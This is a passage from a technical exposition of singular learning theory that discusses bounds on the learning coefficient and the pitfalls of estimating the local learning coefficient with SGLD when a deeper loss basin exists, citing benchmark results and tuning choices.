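1. Let r be the rank of the Hessian at w*. A result called the splitting lemma gives coordinates in which the excess loss is u₁² + … + u_r² + h, where h depends only on the other coordinates and has no quadratic part.
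2. Since w* is a local minimum, h is never negative nearby.
3. By the rule for sums in separate coordinates, the squares contribute r/2 to the coefficient and h contributes at least zero, so λ(w*) ≥ r/2.

If the coefficient is low, the loss curves in only a few directions. MacKay's effective dimension, the sum of μ/(μ + ε) over the eigenvalues μ of the Hessian for a chosen ε > 0, is then also low, because it never exceeds the Hessian's rank. Neither fact limits the loss at w*.

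Muta and Imaizumi's second result comes closer to generalisation. It concerns the covering number, the number of balls of radius τ needed to cover the loss functions that parameters near a minimum produce. A small covering number limits the gap between training loss and population loss for any method that stays in the neighbourhood, Bayesian or not. Around a global minimum w₀ they show that, for some positive constants C and ρ, the covering number is at most

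(1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ(w₀)) for every τ > ρ.

This bound uses 2λ(w₀) where classical bounds use the number of parameters. The bound is stronger when C and ρ are smaller, and it does not cover resolutions finer than ρ.

The proof covers only neighbourhoods of global minimisers and assumes realizability. Under these assumptions, the Hessian equals the Fisher information for the log loss, so a direction in which the loss has no curvature also leaves the model's distribution unchanged to first order. This can fail at a non-global minimum, as on the circle centred on the true mean, where the population loss is constant but the losses on individual data points vary along it. A covering has to account for this variation, which λ(w*) does not reflect.

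### Does gradient descent follow the posterior?

Gradient descent does not find basins in proportion to their posterior mass, and it may never reach the basin with the most mass. The training set also has a fixed size, whereas the balance equation describes what happens as n grows.

The solutions that training reaches can differ greatly from those where the posterior concentrates. With unlimited data, a posterior would put all its mass on the global minima, but most of Huang and colleagues' runs on the population loss did not reach one. Chen and colleagues trained their autoencoder on 1,000 examples, more than enough for the posterior to put more mass on the hexagon than on the pentagon, but they never saw training move from the pentagon to the hexagon.

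The best reply is a narrower claim that Chen and colleagues propose, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It says that when training moves from one critical point to another, the posterior makes the same move at some sample size. Murfet, one of the paper's authors, argued in an online discussion that for large n the only real requirement is that the coefficient rise. This follows from the balance equation, because the loss falls in such a transition and a large enough rise in λ then gives a sample size at which the two basins balance.

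In the autoencoder, the estimated coefficient rose in every transition that Chen and colleagues observed. For two transitions between high-loss configurations, the predicted sample sizes were too small to settle the question without knowing the constants. Most of the transitions also involved four-sided configurations, where the loss is not twice differentiable. The paper proves that these configurations are critical points but not minima.

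This reply explains why the same configurations can appear in training and in the posterior. It doesn't predict which transitions training will make, and a rising coefficient does not show that posterior mass caused a transition. Cullen and colleagues point out that stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size often behaves approximately like sampling from a tempered posterior, which is a more direct link. Volume would then influence training, but only among basins that the noise can reach in the available time.

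Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the logarithm of the time a transition takes depends linearly on the change in free energy, a hypothesis borrowed from the chemistry of reaction rates. Of 500 networks trained on addition modulo 53, 168 grokked, and the predicted relation explained little of the variation in their timing. In 60 runs of the superposition model, the sign of the slope depended on the method used to detect transitions. In chemistry, the rate depends on the height of the barrier between two states, not on the difference between their energies. Lakkapragada leaves estimating such barriers to future work, and the coefficients of the two basins do not determine them.

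## Estimating the coefficient when a deeper basin exists

Exact coefficients are known for only a few kinds of network, so researchers usually estimate them by sampling. Lau and colleagues built the standard method on WBIC. At a non-global minimum, its sampler may move to a deeper basin, which is a separate problem from the variance condition.

### From free energy to an average loss

The local free energy formula gives an estimate of the coefficient if we subtract nL_n(w*) from F_n(B) and divide by log n. But computing F_n(B) requires integrating over a high-dimensional ball, which is very hard. WBIC replaces the integral with an average that a sampler can approximate.

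Suppose we draw parameters from the ball with density proportional to exp(−nβH(w)), where H is the excess loss, and suppose the volume with excess loss below s is s^λ. The average excess loss is then

∫ s · s^(λ−1) exp(−nβs) ds / ∫ s^(λ−1) exp(−nβs) ds = λ/(nβ).

Multiplying by nβ gives λ. With the empirical loss in place of H, the estimator is

λ̂(w*) = nβ [average of L_n(w) − L_n(w*)].

Without sampling noise, any large nβ would work. Lau and colleagues use Watanabe's choice β = 1/log n, which makes the effect of the noise shrink as n grows. This effect shrinks slowly because the random error in λ̂ is of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which is about 2 for λ = 100 and n = 60,000.

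Lau and colleagues also replace the ball with a Gaussian penalty, so the sampler's target density is proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

A larger γ holds the samples closer to w*. If the loss were flat, each coordinate would have a standard deviation of 1/√γ, and the typical distance from w* would be √(d/γ). With γ = 1 and a million parameters, this distance is 1,000, so the penalty constrains the samples much less than a small ball would.

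The sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2)[nβ∇L_m(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where L_m is the loss on a random minibatch of the data, ε is now the step size, and the noise in each coordinate is normal with variance ε. The estimate averages the loss over the chain after discarding an initial stretch, the burn-in.

Minibatches make the method computationally feasible, but the samples are then no longer formally guaranteed to follow the target density, as Furman and Lau (2024) point out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set and corrects its numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, both samplers gave nearly the same estimates for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. A network with the same architecture had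 produced the labels, and both samplers started at that network's parameters, so w* was a global minimum.

### The conjecture about γ

If the ball is small enough, and the variance condition and the other hypotheses hold, the estimator converges to λ(w*) by Watanabe's theorem. For the Gaussian penalty, Lau and colleagues state an expansion of the penalised free energy with some coefficient λ̃(w*), but only conjecture that it equals λ(w*) under certain conditions on γ. They leave the conditions and the proof to future work, and report that all their experiments so far agree with the conjecture.

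A fixed γ is not enough in general. With γ fixed, the Gaussian is a prior that is positive everywhere, so for large n the posterior concentrates on the global minima. When w* is not a global minimum, the leading term of the penalised free energy is therefore nL_n(w₀), where w₀ is a global minimum, rather than the nL_n(w*) in the stated expansion.

Fixing γ can also give the wrong answer when w* is a global minimum. In the earlier example K = (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴, the estimate at (1, 0) converges to 1/4 instead of 1/2, because 1/4 is the coefficient at the origin, which is also a global minimum. This error is bounded, whereas the error at a non-global minimum grows without limit.

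### How a deeper basin takes over

Suppose n = 60,000, γ = 100, and a basin at distance 1 from w* has a loss lower by ΔL = 0.1. With β = 1/log n, nβ is about 5,450. At the bottom of the deeper basin, the lower loss adds nβΔL ≈ 545 to the log density, and the penalty subtracts (100/2) · 1² = 50. The density there is therefore about e^495, or 10^215, times the density at w*.

The basins' volumes also matter. If the deeper basin's coefficient is larger by Δλ, its smaller volume lowers the log of its mass by about Δλ log(nβ), or 8.6Δλ, apart from constants. The basin around w* can hold more mass than the deeper one only if Δλ exceeds about 58. With twice as much data, the threshold rises to about 106.

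A chain that settled in the deeper basin would give an estimate of about λ(w₀) − 545, and a large negative estimate is easy to notice. A chain that spends only a little time there can give a wrong estimate that looks plausible. For example, if both coefficients are 50 and the chain spends 5% of its time in the deeper basin, the estimate is about 23, less than half the true value.

*Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) states that the estimate is strictly positive because w* is a local minimum of the empirical loss. The estimate is guaranteed to be positive only while the samples stay in the region where w* has the lowest loss.

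Chen and colleagues got negative estimates in their autoencoder and traced them to chains that dropped from a high-loss critical point to a lower-loss state. They had used one step size for the whole training run, and it did not suit some of the critical points. For example, with their n = 5,000, a chain that moved from the pentagon to the hexagon would give an estimate of about 8.5 − 12.1 = −3.6, whereas the pentagon's coefficient is 7.

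For the critical points they already knew, Chen and colleagues tuned the step size separately and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. The estimate from a chain that just passes this test is off by about 0.5 at the pentagon, and could be off by 27 in the example with n = 60,000. The rule also favours chains that have explored less.

### Equilibrium inside the basin only

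*Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) points out that WBIC assumes the sampler has reached equilibrium. At a non-global minimum with a weak penalty, full equilibrium would invalidate the estimate, so the chain has to reach equilibrium within the basin around w* but not between basins.

The coefficient at the shallower minimum can still be estimated if a high enough barrier separates the basins. For Langevin dynamics with small steps, the expected time to cross a barrier of height h grows roughly like exp(nβh). With nβ = 5,450, a barrier of only 0.01 contributes a factor of e^54.5, or about 5 × 10²³. A chain of a few thousand steps may therefore never leave the shallower basin, and its estimate can be good because it has not converged to the target distribution, which has nearly all its mass in the deeper basin.

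However, the barrier does not guarantee that a chain stays in the basin, because networks have many directions in which to leave and the lowest barrier may be tiny. A large step can also jump over a barrier that small steps would not cross. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) lists escape to better optima as a typical failure when the penalty is too weak, and recommends plotting the running estimate for each chain to detect it.

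### Confining the sampler

Restricting the sampler to a hard ball around w* is the remedy closest to the theory. If w* has the lowest population loss in the ball, the ball contains no deeper basin, and the estimator converges under the variance condition. But we would have to choose a radius without knowing where the loss first falls below L(w*). The sampler would also need a rule for steps that cross the boundary. This rule matters a great deal in high dimensions because almost all of a ball's volume lies near its surface.

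Another remedy is to strengthen the penalty. In the example, w* has a higher density than the deeper basin once γ exceeds about 1,090. The table shows how such a penalty changes the estimate in a single direction, assuming the chain stays in the basin and sampling noise is negligible. The correct values are 1/2 for an excess loss of w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

| γ | Penalty at distance 1 | Estimate for w² | Estimate for w⁴ |
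|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 1,100 | 550 | 0.45 | 0.01 |

A penalty strong enough to outweigh the deeper basin's loss advantage of 545 also removes almost all of the degenerate direction's contribution, which the coefficient is meant to measure.

Letting γ grow with n does not solve this problem:

1. If γ grows more slowly than nβ, the loss advantage nβΔL eventually exceeds the penalty at any fixed distance. The estimate goes to minus infinity.
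2. If γ = c·nβ for a constant c large enough to keep the mass at w*, the samples follow the loss H(w) + (c/2)‖w − w*‖². The estimate then converges to ½ Σ μ/(μ + c), summed over the eigenvalues μ of the Hessian at w*.
3. If γ grows faster than nβ, the penalty dominates everywhere and the estimate goes to zero.

The limit in the second case is half of MacKay's effective dimension. It is always below λ(w*), because the coefficient is at least half the Hessian's rank. So if the parameter space contains a deeper basin, no choice of γ as a function of n alone makes the equilibrium estimate converge to λ(w*). The second option can still give an accurate estimate in practice if the loss in each direction is either flat or clearly curved and c is small compared with the curvatures.

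Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, and warn that a large γ can outweigh the gradient of the loss. If chains fall to a lower loss, they recommend reducing the step size and lengthening the chain.

Shortening the chain gives the sampler less time to explore the basin as well as to escape it. Lau and colleagues advise running the chain until its loss stops rising, because stopping while the loss is still rising, even slowly, can seriously underestimate the coefficient. A short chain is therefore useful only if the estimate plateaus, barely changing over a range of chain lengths, before the sampler escapes.

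In many experiments, the chain stays near its starting point more because it is short than because of the penalty. In a flat direction, the noise from T steps of size ε moves each coordinate by about √(εT). *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses ε = 0.00005, 4,000 steps and γ = 0.01, so the noise moves a coordinate by about 0.45, while the penalty alone would allow a standard deviation of 10. For their image networks, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, 3,000 steps and γ = 1, so the noise moves a coordinate by about 0.024, while the penalty alone would allow a standard deviation of 1.

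In very large models, SGLD chains can leave w* for much worse parameters rather than for a deeper basin. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports a loss of 1.38 nats at the final checkpoint but an average of 10.56 along the chains, close to the 10.8 from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens. Without the gradient term, the average was 11.59, so the chains were close to a pure random walk. Holding them near w* required a γ of about 700,000, seven orders of magnitude above the original setting. At that strength, the gradient of the loss had almost no influence, and the chains sampled the Gaussian defined by the penalty.

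### Lower values of nβ

Many experiments also set nβ below n/log n because the sampler behaves better. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* uses nβ = 30, after raising it as far towards n/log n as stable sampling allowed. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, give nβ = 10, γ = 300 and chains of 100 steps as typical settings for a language model with 6.9 billion parameters.

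With those settings, a basin at distance 1 with a loss lower by 0.1 gains 1 from its lower loss and loses 150 to the penalty, so it no longer draws the samples away from w*. However, the average excess loss of the samples is always λ̂/(nβ), so an estimate of 20 means that the samples are on average 2 nats worse than w*. At nβ = 5,450, the same estimate would mean 0.004 nats. With a low nβ, the estimate therefore describes the landscape at a coarse scale, where the volume may grow at a different rate from the one that defines λ(w*).

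### When w* is not a minimum

Training normally stops where the population loss still has a small slope, so the estimator has no exact target. Lau and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem by training deep linear networks with stochastic gradient descent and estimating the coefficient where training ended. The estimates remained accurate.

A slope lowers the estimate because the chain drifts downhill. If the gradient has length g and the loss is otherwise flat, the average position shifts by nβg/γ, which changes the estimate by −(nβg)²/γ. For g = 0.1, the change is only −0.003 at nβ = 10 and γ = 300. At nβ = 5,450 and γ = 100, it would be about −3,000 if the slope continued that far. At low nβ, the estimate can therefore barely change even when w* is not a minimum.

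Chen and Murfet think trained language models are unlikely to be at local minima of the population loss. In their view, the estimates still look sensible because they reflect a simplified version of the data distribution. They use a singular value decomposition to split the probabilities of continuations given contexts into modes. In one mode from a large text corpus, for example, contexts such as "in response" and "in order" predict the word "to". Dropping the weaker modes beyond a cutoff gives the simplified, or effective, distribution.

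To compare the two distributions, Chen and Murfet run two SGLD chains from the same point with the same noise. One uses gradients from the real data and the other uses gradients from the effective distribution. Suppose that, throughout the region the chains visit,

- the two population gradients differ by less than A,
- the two population losses differ by less than B,
- the gradient of the loss changes by at most M per unit of distance, with nβM < γ, and
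- the loss itself changes by at most Q per unit of distance.

If the step size is constant and not too large, the penalty pulls the chains together faster than the gradients can drive them apart. For large enough samples and minibatches, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by at most about

nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB.

So the weaker modes have little effect on the estimate if the model is insensitive to them. A larger β weakens the bound unless A and B also shrink, which requires keeping more modes. Chen and Murfet therefore describe the inverse temperature as controlling the measurement's resolution.

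The condition nβM < γ is restrictive. For nβ = 10 and γ = 300, it requires M < 30, but the largest Hessian eigenvalue in a trained image network with 270,000 parameters was about 150. Chen and Murfet found no comparable figures for large transformers.

When the condition does hold, the penalty is stronger than any negative curvature in that region, so the penalised loss is convex there, which also rules out competition from a deeper basin. But a penalty this strong distorts the estimate. At equilibrium, a quadratic direction with curvature μ contributes ½μ/(μ + γ/(nβ)). Since μ is at most M, this is less than 1/4, whereas the correct contribution is 1/2.

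The theorem shows that two estimates are close to each other, but it does not show that either is close to a true coefficient. Chen and Murfet suggest but do not prove that w* may be a local minimum of the effective loss even if it is not one of the population loss. If the network had learned the remaining modes exactly, the effective distribution would be p(·|w*), and the coefficient would be the divergence-based λ_D(w*) instead of λ(w*).

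### What the benchmarks test

*From Global to Local* compares five samplers on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, whose local learning coefficients are known exactly. The labels come from a linear map plus noise, and each network can represent that map, so the truth is always realizable. Every test point reproduces the map and is therefore a global minimum.

Even in this favourable setting, the results depend on the sampler and on how degenerate the point is. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. Two variants that adapt the step size to each parameter worked over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the coefficients more reliably, but overestimated the coefficient at typical minima. The standard convergence theorems for SGLD do not apply, because they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and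 the gradient of a deep linear network's loss exceeds it. It is still not known what determines the region that a chain effectively explores.

Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, provide another source of exact values, an algorithm that computes the learning coefficient of any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. They applied it to networks that repeat one layer with two parameters and raise each unit's value to a fixed power between layers. When that power was two, the results with SGLD were as follows.

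| Layers | Exact coefficient | SGLD estimate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.677 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.154 | 38.4% |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.038 | 64.5% |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.014 | 72.0% |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.006 | 75.2% |

SGLD ranked the networks correctly but underestimated every coefficient. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues used the same sampler settings throughout and caution that the estimates are sensitive to them. Part of the error probably comes from chain length, since 10,000 steps of size 0.00001 spread a coordinate by only about 0.3, and the deeper networks' loss is almost flat over that distance. The true distribution is realizable here too, and the network at the test point reproduces it.

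Neither benchmark can detect an escape to a lower loss, because both start at a global minimum of the population loss. The autoencoder of Chen and colleagues is a closer test, since its pentagon is a non-global minimum with a known coefficient. But it has only 18 parameters, and their results there relied on tuning step sizes and discarding chains.

It would be easy to build better tests. The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues needs only a polynomial, so it can also handle the excess loss at a non-global minimum. The hidden unit split in two, with coefficient 5/2, would test whether chains stay in a basin that satisfies the variance condition. The model whose mean stays close to a circle would test a basin that violates the condition, where the estimate converges to 1/2 instead of 1/4 even if the chain never escapes.

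### Measuring the variance ratio

The same sampling runs could provide evidence about the variance condition. For each sampled parameter w, we would record the log density ratio f on every example in a held-out set and compare the average of f² with the average of f. The estimator already needs losses at w, so this adds little computation. Held-out data are necessary because training has fitted w* to the training set. A clearly negative average of f would show that w* is not the lowest point nearby.

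Repeating the run at larger values of nβ brings the samples closer to w*. If nβ rises from 10 to 1,000, the average excess loss falls by a factor of about 100. The ratio should level off if the condition holds, but it would rise about tenfold in the model whose mean stays close to a circle.

In a large network, ordinary samples could easily miss a violation. Suppose there are 1,000 regular directions and one direction like the one in the circle model. At nβ = 1,000, the regular directions together contribute more than 1 to the average of f², while the bad direction contributes only about 0.01. The condition concerns the worst direction, so we have to search for that direction.

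One way to test the condition is to look for the direction v that maximises vᵀIv/vᵀJv, the earlier ratio of gradient variance to curvature. Iterative methods can find v without storing I or J, because they need only products of these matrices with vectors. We could then measure the ratio at points along v closer and closer to w*. No finite experiment can prove that the ratio stays bounded as we approach w*, but a steady rise would be strong evidence against the condition.

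For a language model, one data point is a whole context, so we would have to sum f over its tokens before squaring. Squaring token by token would leave out the correlations between tokens, and those correlations can make the variance much larger.
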